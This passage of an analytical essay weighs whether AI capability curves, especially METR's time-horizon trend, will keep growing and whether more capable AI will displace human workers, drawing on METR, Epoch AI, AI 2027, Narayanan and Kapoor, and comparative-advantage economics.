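Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's time-horizon paper, allowed for a slowdown in inputs in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He assumed that the computation available for AI grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, consistent with Epoch AI's near-term estimates, and that its growth then slows from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. He also assumed that the human workforce in AI development doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year.

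Kwa estimated that software efficiency currently improves fivefold a year. Combined with 2.6-fold growth in hardware, this makes effective compute grow about 13-fold a year. If hardware grew at its slowest rate and software still improved fivefold, effective compute would grow 6.25-fold. Assuming the time horizon doubles whenever effective compute rises by some fixed factor, the doubling time would then lengthen by roughly 40%, from METR's recent estimate of 3.6 months to about five months.

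The slowdown would be worse if software progress also slowed, which might happen because researchers need computation for their experiments. If software improved only 1.5-fold a year, the doubling time would be about 15 months. Even then, going from a 16-hour horizon to a working month would take a little over four years. Scarce inputs could therefore delay a crossing by years, but they would prevent it only if they almost stopped growth.

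In Kwa's own model, AI does 99% of the work of AI research by late 2032 in the median case, despite the slowdown in inputs. He thinks a much later date would require either a deliberate slowdown or a combination of misfortunes: computation and human labor grow slowly from about 2030, nobody finds a better design for AI systems, and companies find nothing new worth spending on.

### When one technology replaces another

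Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows a sigmoid but expected a new one to take over as the old one slowed. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) describes Kurzweil's exponential as the envelope of these successive sigmoids. If one technology levels off at 10 units, the next at 100 and the next at 1,000, and each takes off as its predecessor slows, the combined level rises about tenfold with each new technology. The growth looks exponential for as long as successors keep arriving.

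AI has advanced in much this way so far. Kwa lists four things companies have scaled up: training on text, training on human feedback, training by trial and error to act as agents, and the computation a model uses while answering. He thinks one or two more could keep progress going.

Modis replies that the envelope is a sigmoid too. The stable chemical elements were discovered in four waves over three centuries, and Italy's railways were built in three waves. Both processes ended because there are only so many stable elements and Italy needs only so much track. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on ways to improve AI, so the examples show that an envelope can level off, but not when this one will.

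Modis also looks for signs of exhaustion in how quickly products replace one another. Product lifetimes lengthen up to the middle of the envelope and shorten afterward, so if new models of a computer arrive three times as often as they used to, he would infer that the technology behind them is about 87% exhausted. AI fits this test poorly. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, yet the measured time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12.

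### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

In the logistic equation, a ceiling $L$ reduces the growth rate by a fraction $y/L$, where $y$ is the current level. At a level of 10, a ceiling of 100 reduces the growth rate by 10%, while a ceiling of 10,000 reduces it by 0.1%. Telling these two futures apart at that level would require detecting a difference of about 10% in the growth rate.

The difference in the level itself is just as hard to see. If a sigmoid has covered a fraction $p$ of the distance to its ceiling, the exponential it initially followed is higher by a fraction $p/(1-p)$.

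| Share of ceiling reached | Cut in growth rate | How far the exponential is above the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 20% | 25% |
| 50% (inflection point) | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 400% |

At the inflection point, the exponential is twice as high as the sigmoid. METR's measurements of the most capable models are uncertain by about a factor of two, and sometimes more. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, runs from about half the central estimate to more than three times it. A single measurement with that much uncertainty could not show that growth had fallen below the exponential until after the inflection point.

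Many measurements together are more informative than one, especially if they share the same error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that grows with task length is a bigger problem because it can bend the curve. For instance, if METR timed stronger professionals on its harder tasks, it would underestimate how long those tasks take, and growth would appear slower than it is. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

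METR's choice of statistical model adds further uncertainty at the top of the curve, where a slowdown would appear. In a note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that one correction could shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

The fitted ceiling also depends on the years included. Modis fitted a sigmoid to world population from 1900 to 2009, and it flattens out during this century. When he fitted one to the past 2,000 years, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion people in the year 2700, more than 200 times today's population. He gives an uncertainty of up to 75% either way for a ceiling estimated from such an early part of the curve, but his two fits differ by far more.

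### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

Ge and colleagues stated the skeptical view in a form that could be tested against later data. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The sigmoid's inflection point fell on June 6, 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

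That comparison is weak evidence about which curve is right, because the sigmoid was fitted to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms. Each fit minimizes a different kind of error, and the errors of 27 and 340 are both of the kind the sigmoid's fit minimizes. Fitting to the horizons themselves also gives later models much more weight. If a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 200 seconds instead of 2, it is wrong by a factor of 100 but by only 3.3 minutes. An error of 10% on GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes is almost 14 minutes, and once squared it counts about 17 times as much. The sigmoid's fit therefore depends mostly on the last few models and hardly at all on the early years, when the horizon grew by a factor of hundreds. On a linear scale, those last few models lie roughly on a straight line, like the middle of a sigmoid. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison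 isn't fair, and that they tested their curves only on the data they had fitted them to.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so this one levels off at roughly twice the horizons of mid-2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures at the time as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. That puts the ceiling between three and four hours.

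Later models went well past the fitted sigmoid's ceiling. METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, in December 2025, before the paper appeared. In February 2026 it measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on that result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR had also revised its tasks by then, which lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the same adjustment applies to the ceiling, it rises to at most about six hours, which is just inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. But the interval for Claude Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, above even the adjusted ceiling, so the sigmoid was wrong within months.

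### Splitting ability into two parts

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with a reason for the leveling off. They divided ability into what a language model can do by itself and what it gains from training to reason step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b\,(1 + \gamma_2\, r)$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, $b$ is base ability, and $r$ is reasoning ability, which is zero for models without reasoning training. The parameters $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much $b$ and $r$ each contribute. When $b$ and $r$ are each modelled as a sigmoid, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. On this account, reasoning became the main source of growth just as base ability slowed, and growth will end unless someone makes another breakthrough of similar size.

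They supported this with a theorem about a simplified case, in which ability is the product of $k$ sigmoids spaced evenly in time:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \alpha \ge 2$$

where $x$ is time and $\alpha$ is the gap between one inflection point and the next. At first, $f$ grows like $e^{kx}$. Between the first and last inflection points, it behaves roughly like

$$\exp\left[-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right]$$

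and after the last one it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

Each component adds about one unit to the growth rate until that component levels off. With five components, the rate falls in steps from 5 to 0, so the doubling time keeps getting longer. In METR's record, however, the doubling time has shortened since 2024. The two-component model can reproduce a speed-up because reasoning is added partway through, but the theorem does not cover components added later. It proves that the product of a fixed set of sigmoids must level off. How many more components AI will gain depends on future research, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the field.

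The two-component model has held up better than the single sigmoid, but partly because its projections stay close to METR's original trend until July 2026 and flatten only after that. The model's projections and the original trend were both too low in the spring, when the trend implied a horizon of under 7 hours and METR measured 16 hours or more. According to Newsroom America, METR still found exponential improvement in some abilities in November. This is evidence against a plateau in the second half of 2026, although a few months are a short test.

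METR did not fit a sigmoid, both because estimated ceilings are unstable and because it saw no sign of growth slowing. The lack of slowing sets a minimum for the ceiling. If a logistic curve has kept at least four fifths of its original growth rate, it is at most a fifth of the way to its ceiling. A horizon of 16 hours would then imply a ceiling of at least 80 hours, or about half a working month. But this reasoning works only for a limit that slows growth gradually. A ban on large training runs could stop growth without slowing it first.

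### Growth faster than exponential

Some forecasters make the opposite choice and assume that the curve will bend upward. The timeline model behind *AI 2027* gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and another 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. It started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The successive doublings take

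$$4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}$$

in total, even though there are infinitely many of them. After $t$ months, the horizon is

$$H = 15 \text{ minutes} \times \left(1 - \frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.58}$$

| Months from start | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
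| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objects that the model's forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether it starts at 15 minutes or at 15 nanoseconds. The target also makes little difference. The model's two main forecasters disagreed about the horizon an AI would need to be a "superhuman coder", meaning it could do an AI researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply than a person. One chose a month and a half and the other ten years. On the accelerating curve, the horizon reaches these levels less than eight months apart. If it instead kept doubling every 4.5 months, the gap would be more than two years.

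The case for the curve therefore depends on reasons for its shape. The forecasters' main reason was that longer tasks need few new skills. Someone who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, whereas going from an hour to a week requires learning to plan. Going from an hour's work to a week's takes between five and six doublings, as does going from a week's to a year's. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, getting from a week to a year takes a little over half as long as getting from an hour to a week. titotal doubts that longer tasks need few new skills, because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. An amateur following tutorials might finish a week's job, but a year's job usually needs someone with years of experience. Neither side has measured how hard such long tasks are for AI.

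The forecasters also noted a flaw in the argument that a fully general AI would have an infinite horizon. METR counts an AI's successes and failures without comparing them with people's, so an AI could beat every human at tasks of every length and still have a finite horizon if it failed more often as tasks got longer.

METR's 11 data points do little to constrain the choice of curve. For example, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three parameters. The two fit almost equally well, but one gives an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. With six curves, each defensible if some of the points can be explained away, titotal got dates for the superhuman coder ranging from 2026 to never.

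The *AI 2027* team later replaced the model with a more elaborate one with 33 parameters. One parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. METR reports that changing it alone could move the date of the first AI able to do all the coding in AI research from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value, and he left time horizons out of his own model.

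### Testing the curves on later data

Fitting each curve to the early data and checking how well it predicts the rest is a better test than closeness of fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did this with eight curves and four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a fixed date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the first part of the record, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated both steps.

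On three of the four measures, progress from 2023 onward sped up rather than following a single straight line. The best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate precisely.

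WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, so any acceleration would be hard to detect.

Part of the speed-up in METR's data may come from how METR measures difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. But this can't explain the acceleration in the mathematics index, which doesn't use human working times.

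Epoch AI's results fit Kurzweil's picture, in which a new technology takes over and growth continues, better than they fit any smooth curve. They are also compatible with the two-component model of Ge and colleagues, as long as the line for reasoning models has yet to bend. Epoch AI did not test whether that bend is coming, because none of the eight curves was a sigmoid. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models by trial and error. Progress in other kinds of work may not have accelerated.

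The most direct way to look for a coming slowdown is to ask whether research inside AI companies is getting harder. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck and no strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

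## The view that more capable AI will not displace people

AI could keep improving as fast as the steepest curves suggest and still not displace people. Before a machine that can do a job replaces the people doing it, someone has to build a product around it, employers have to buy the product, and workplaces have to change to get much use out of it. People who stress these steps reject premise 5, that reaching the human level brings displacement.

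The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the best-known case of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Their use of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, with people and organizations in control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they say they would expect slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. Whether a new model is impressive or disappointing is therefore not evidence for or against their view. Better evidence against it would be AI changing the economy much faster than earlier technologies did, or people losing control of AI.

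### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: inventing a method, turning it into products, getting people to use them, and reorganizing work and institutions around them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure and limits.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
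| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps | Unreliability, and the last steps to a usable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

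Capability curves cover only the first row. A model that usually succeeds may still be too unreliable to sell. If an AI agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the result, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. *Lab vs. Life*, a summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that the two checked in draft, quotes their example of a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool, made by the medical software company Epic, seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

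Narayanan's example of the last stage is the electrification of factories. A steam engine drove all of a factory's machines through a central shaft, and replacing it with an electric motor gained the owner little. The large gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories around a separate motor for each machine.

Early stages also have to wait for lessons from later ones. AlphaZero needed only three hours of play against itself to become better at chess than any human, because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars had to learn on real roads, which took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many valuable skills to resemble driving more than chess. Companies keep some of the necessary knowledge secret, and employees know much of the rest but haven't written it down. Discoveries in medicine or economic policy require experiments on people, which societies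 probably won't let anyone scale up quickly.

This argument is strong for hospitals and roads but weaker for software and mathematics, which AI can practice entirely on a computer. *Lab vs. Life* adds that AI might be flexible enough to adapt to a job, whereas earlier technologies forced employers to redesign the job. Employers had to rearrange factories to use electric motors, but an AI agent that reads email and uses existing software could fit into an office designed for people. It would still face laws and liability rules written for people.

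### A billion users and a few working hours

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its effect depends on how long they use it and for what. This is their answer to the argument that AI's number of users shows it is spreading unusually fast. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. But almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

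Their other main figure comes from an August 2024 study, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The study found that this use raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the productivity gain by the share of hours gives a gain of about 25% in the hours when people used AI. The total gain was small because people used AI so little, and it could grow a great deal if they used it more.

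These figures are old and date from when using AI mostly meant typing questions into a chatbot. An agent can work for hours while its user does something else, so the hours people spend with AI may understate how much work it does. Narayanan and Kapoor also dismissed a popular chart of ChatGPT's first two months, noting that growth had slowed sharply once the curious early users had signed up. The slowdown didn't last, but they are still right that counting users doesn't measure whether anyone's work has changed.

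Slow adoption might only postpone displacement. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects don't show that AI resembles past technologies, because even an unprecedented technology could have gradual effects at first. Some forecasters who doubt that AI will take off soon still don't expect a long wait for full automation. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives only about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces, before 2029, AI more competent than any human expert, but has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue only against displacement in the foreseeable future. They don't claim that progress will stop after the decades they describe, and say they don't know what comes next.

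### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's case that people will stay in control depends on distinguishing intelligence, the ability to think, from power, the ability to make things happen. People today control their environment far more than their distant ancestors did, with nearly the same genes, because of their tools, knowledge and institutions. A more intelligent machine therefore needn't be more powerful, and people who use AI as a tool become more capable themselves. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, attacks the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, on the grounds that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

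The distinction defeats any argument that infers control directly from superior intelligence. But if power comes from shared knowledge and cooperation, large numbers of AI copies might acquire it the same way.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep power rather than hand it over to AI. As AI does more of the work, they think a growing share of human jobs will consist of telling it what to do and checking the results. They list many ways to keep a system within bounds, such as monitoring it, giving it only the abilities its job requires, and having simpler, more trusted AI supervise it. They expect companies to pay for this because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

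That commercial reason weakens as AI improves. Suppose that checking a piece of work costs $5 and catches any mistake, and that a mistake would cost $1,000. If AI makes such a mistake in one task out of 20, checking saves an average of $50 per task. If the rate falls to one in 1,000, checking saves only $1, and a firm that stops checking can undercut one that continues. This is the competitive pressure that drives gradual disempowerment, and only liability, regulation or customers' preferences would then keep the human checker in place. An executive who always follows AI's advice has little real control, and *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all big decisions to AI.

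Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the machine's advice won't be much better than a well-equipped person's. They think chess is unusual in leaving so much room to improve on human ability, and that in many other fields chance limits how well anyone can do. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The second prediction already looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real charitable donations. Donating isn't necessarily against the donor's interests, so this doesn't test the prediction exactly, but it suggests that trained people are well short of the limit of persuasion.

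### The restatement of 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They call advanced AI a transformative technology, but hold that human and organizational change will limit the pace of its effects more than AI's capabilities will. They want serious institutional reform, and they want society to become more resilient rather than rely mainly on making AI systems behave as intended.

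Kapoor and colleagues place their view on a chart with one axis for how seriously people take AI's potential and another for how seriously they take the bottlenecks between capability and effect. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who hope to keep society safe mainly by slowing the technology. Others take only the bottlenecks seriously and treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously and think too few others do.

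The central causal claim is unchanged, but the emphasis has moved. The 2025 essay said that keeping control of AI required no drastic policies, while the restatement says that adapting to AI will require dramatic institutional change. These claims are compatible, since a society could keep control of AI and still have to rebuild its schools and courts. None of the four theses summarizing Kapoor and colleagues' worldview mentions decades. The largest change concerns AI that improves itself. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed it because they thought a better-designed AI would still face the same obstacles in the outside world. They conceded in a footnote, though, that they were more likely to be wrong if self-improving AI arrived. Measuring progress toward it is now the first item on their research agenda, although they think AI still does much worse at open-ended research than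 at tasks a computer can check.

Kapoor and colleagues also now stress removing bottlenecks. If AI designs new drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years, they ask how to speed up the testing, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. People who defend existing arrangements often end the discussion once they have pointed out the delay. Kapoor and colleagues likewise criticize resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

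This makes the position more useful as policy but less reassuring about jobs. A rule that keeps self-driving taxis off the road also protects taxi drivers, so removing it brings both the benefits and the displacement sooner. If people are to keep their place as reformers remove the bottlenecks, institutions will have to protect them deliberately. The history of slow adoption can't be used to predict whether societies will build such institutions, because that depends on politics.

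### Whether there is a single line to cross

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejected the idea that machines will rise past a human level. He argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. A calculator is far better than us at arithmetic, and a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, but neither is more intelligent than a person overall. Kelly also denied that human minds are general-purpose, and he expected cost to limit imitations of human thought in other materials. He added that intelligence is only one ingredient of progress, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about experiments.

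If ability had only two dimensions and people scored 5 on both, a machine that scored 9 and 2 would be neither above people nor below them, so there would be no date on which it overtook them. But a machine that scored 9 and 6 would be ahead on both. Kelly's argument is therefore a sound objection to premise 4 when someone picks one date on one curve as the moment machines become smarter than us. Machines could still pass us on one dimension after another, at different dates, and a particular job may use only a few of those dimensions.

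### Comparative advantage

Some economists argue that people could keep well-paid work even if machines were better at every task. The argument comes from David Ricardo, who showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Each gains by specializing in the work where its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest, which is its comparative advantage. The economist Noah Smith applied this to AI in 2024, reasoning that computing power is limited, so a computer that does one job is unavailable for another.

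Here is an invented example with two tasks.

| | Candidate drugs assessed per hour | Invoices checked per hour | Drugs given up per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Person | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |

Suppose a computer is better than people at both checking invoices and assessing drugs. A company has 10 hours of computing and 50 hours of human labor, and must check 1,000 invoices. If the computer checks them, it uses all 10 hours, and the people assess 50 drugs. If the people check them, they use all 50 hours, and the computer assesses 1,000 drugs. The company can therefore assess 20 times as many drugs by paying people to check the invoices, even though the computer is better at checking them.

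The same example shows how much it will pay them. A person checks 20 invoices in an hour, which would take the computer 12 minutes, so the company won't pay more for an hour of labor than for 12 minutes of computing. In general, the highest wage for a task is

$$w = r \times \frac{h}{a}$$

where $r$ is the rent for an hour of computing, and $h$ and $a$ are what a person and the computer produce in an hour. If each assessment is worth $2, the computer can earn $200 an hour assessing drugs. Someone who wants it for invoices has to match that, so the wage can be as high as $40. Suppose also that a person needs to earn $10 an hour to live.

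| Situation | Rent per computer-hour | Invoices per computer-hour | Highest wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200 | 100 | $40 |
| AI ten times better at both tasks | $2,000 | 1,000 | $40 |
| AI ten times better at invoices only | $200 | 1,000 | $4 |
| Computing so plentiful that its rent falls tenfold | $20 | 100 | $4 |

The second row shows the case most favorable to the economists' argument. AI has improved enormously, but the wage is unchanged because the computer's time has become more valuable at the same rate. This holds only if assessing each drug stays equally valuable no matter how many the computers assess, and if computing stays scarce.

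In the last two rows, people still have a comparative advantage in checking invoices, but the wage is below the cost of living. Computing could become that cheap fairly soon. A high rent encourages companies to build more computers, and the extra supply brings the rent down. If the rent fell in line with the price of computation, which Cotra assumed would halve every two and a half years, the wage would drop from $40 to $10 in five years, unless companies found more valuable work for computers. The cost of living could rise in the meantime if data centers raised the price of electricity and land.

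The formula sets no limit on wages for work that only a person can do, such as a live performance by a human musician, but nobody knows how many people such work could support. People could also live on something other than wages, such as a share of the income from the computers. Comparative advantage does not by itself guarantee either source of income. It also doesn't determine who makes the decisions, since a person could earn a good wage in an economy that machines run.

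### What employment figures show so far

If AI were already displacing people on a large scale, the effect should appear in employment data. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to *1m+ missing jobs* from Axios. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The report treats AI as a possible cause.

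The 1.5 million figure is the gap between actual employment and an extrapolation of the earlier trend, so it depends on whether that trend would otherwise have continued. The timing also fits other explanations. In April 2023, ChatGPT was less than five months old, and few companies had had time to reorganize around it. The Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates for a year, and many technology companies had hired more people during the pandemic than they turned out to need. Either the higher rates or the earlier overhiring could have led employers to stop hiring without laying anyone off.

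If AI is the main cause, the gap should be widest in the occupations and companies that use it most, and should have grown as agents improved in 2025 and 2026. Comparing white-collar work with all other work is too crude to show this, because higher interest rates also hurt some industries, such as software, more than others, such as health care. The figures show that the economy was still adding jobs overall, as one would expect if people were moving to work where they keep an advantage. But job counts don't measure pay, and in the invoice example the wage fell from $40 to $4 before anyone had to lose a job.

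## Whether the curves measure ability that matters

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every capability curve and still doubt that machines will displace people. Other critics dispute premise 1, the claim that the plotted quantity tracks ability. METR's line may be straight and its slope well measured, but METR chose most of its tasks partly because a program can score them, whereas employers care whether AI can do the work they pay for.

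A capability curve can misrepresent how good AI is at real work or how fast it is improving at it. If AI is worse at real work than at test tasks but improves as fast at both, it reaches the human level a fixed time later than the curve implies. If it improves more slowly at real work, the delay gets longer every year, and we can't use the curve to predict when machines will match people at their jobs. Critics have strong evidence that AI is worse at real work than at test tasks, but much weaker evidence that it improves more slowly.

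### Who the humans were

METR expresses AI's ability in hours of human work, so errors in measuring human performance carry over into its estimates of AI ability. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines in AI research. They concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm claims that machines outperform people.

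METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, but typically only about four people attempted each one. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable human time and relied on an expert's figure instead. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR's Thomas Kwa adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster than the people METR timed. Other choices shortened METR's human times. METR used the geometric mean, and the arithmetic mean would have given times about 25% longer. METR also left out failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But when someone gives up after six hours, that is evidence that the task can take longer. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

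None of this changes a forecast much. Even a 47% error is little more than half a doubling, or about two months at METR's recent pace. Such errors matter more for claims that a model has already overtaken skilled professionals, because the result of such a close comparison can depend on which professionals METR hired and how it averaged their times.

The longest tasks are a more serious problem, because METR estimated most of their lengths without timing anyone. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent speed-up of 2025. If METR's estimates for long tasks were twice as long as they should be, but its times for short tasks were right, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon would be 8 hours instead of 16, while o3's horizon from a year earlier would still be 121 minutes. The doubling time over that year would then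 be six months instead of four, and most of the apparent acceleration would disappear.

The same error would barely affect the long-run trend. From GPT-2's 2 seconds to 16 hours there are almost 15 doublings in a little over seven years, or one every 5.8 months. Halving the last figure changes that to 6.2 months. So the baselines are good enough to show that horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, but they are a shaky basis for the claim that growth has recently sped up. (The speed-up in Epoch AI's mathematics index doesn't depend on them.)

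### Why equal steps may not be equal gains

Even with perfectly measured human times, we wouldn't know how hard a task is for a machine. METR assumes in its formula that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They used an item-response model, which, like the Epoch index, estimates ability and difficulty together from the results.

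In a simplified form, their model of the chance $p$ that an AI completes a task of human length $t$ is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\, f(\log t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the AI's ability, $f$ converts human time into difficulty, and the logarithms are natural ones. METR's method makes $f$ a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend in any way the data suggested, provided that longer tasks never became easier on average. The fitted line was close to straight for most lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI with a 15-minute horizon therefore has nearly four times the horizon of one at 4 minutes, yet its chances of success are only slightly better at every task length.

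To check that the bend was real, they divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups, fitted the model to four groups at a time and predicted the results on the fifth. Their predictions beat those of the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried. Much of the improvement came from six AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the straight and bent lines gave nearly the same predictions. The correction therefore changes our view of progress a few years ago much more than it changes the latest horizons.

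Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Neither their model nor METR's uses release dates, so the fitting method can't have produced the trend.

They also plotted each AI's ability, $\alpha$, instead of its horizon. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly ($R^2$ = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore record software ability very well, but in a slightly wrong unit. That supports premise 1 for software but weakens premise 4, because extending the line to a working month requires the unit to be right.

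A steady rise in $\alpha$ corresponds to exponential growth in hours, as on the Epoch index. Neither unit measures what a given increase is worth to an employer, so the shape of the curve alone can't show that AI's usefulness is growing exponentially.

The method doesn't extend safely to longer tasks either. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily with task length beyond about 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks at the time. AI could get from 30-hour tasks to month-long ones much sooner than the trend implies if difficulty flattens out in that range, or much later if it steepens, and no check on the existing tasks would reveal beforehand which will happen.

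### Where length predicts little

Within METR's software suite, human time predicts an AI's success well overall. Nguyen and Fithian assumed that the tasks represent real software work and that an hour of human time means the same thing across tasks. Both assumptions are harder to defend outside software. When METR tried its method on questions about videos, human time poorly predicted which questions the AI could answer. OpenAI found something similar with SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance software jobs. METR notes that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, didn't correlate with the model's success rate, and Kwa admits he doesn't know why.

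In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labor-market tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the study found that how long a task takes a human poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant work. This is a stronger objection than the one about video, because it covers the kinds of tasks people do for a living.

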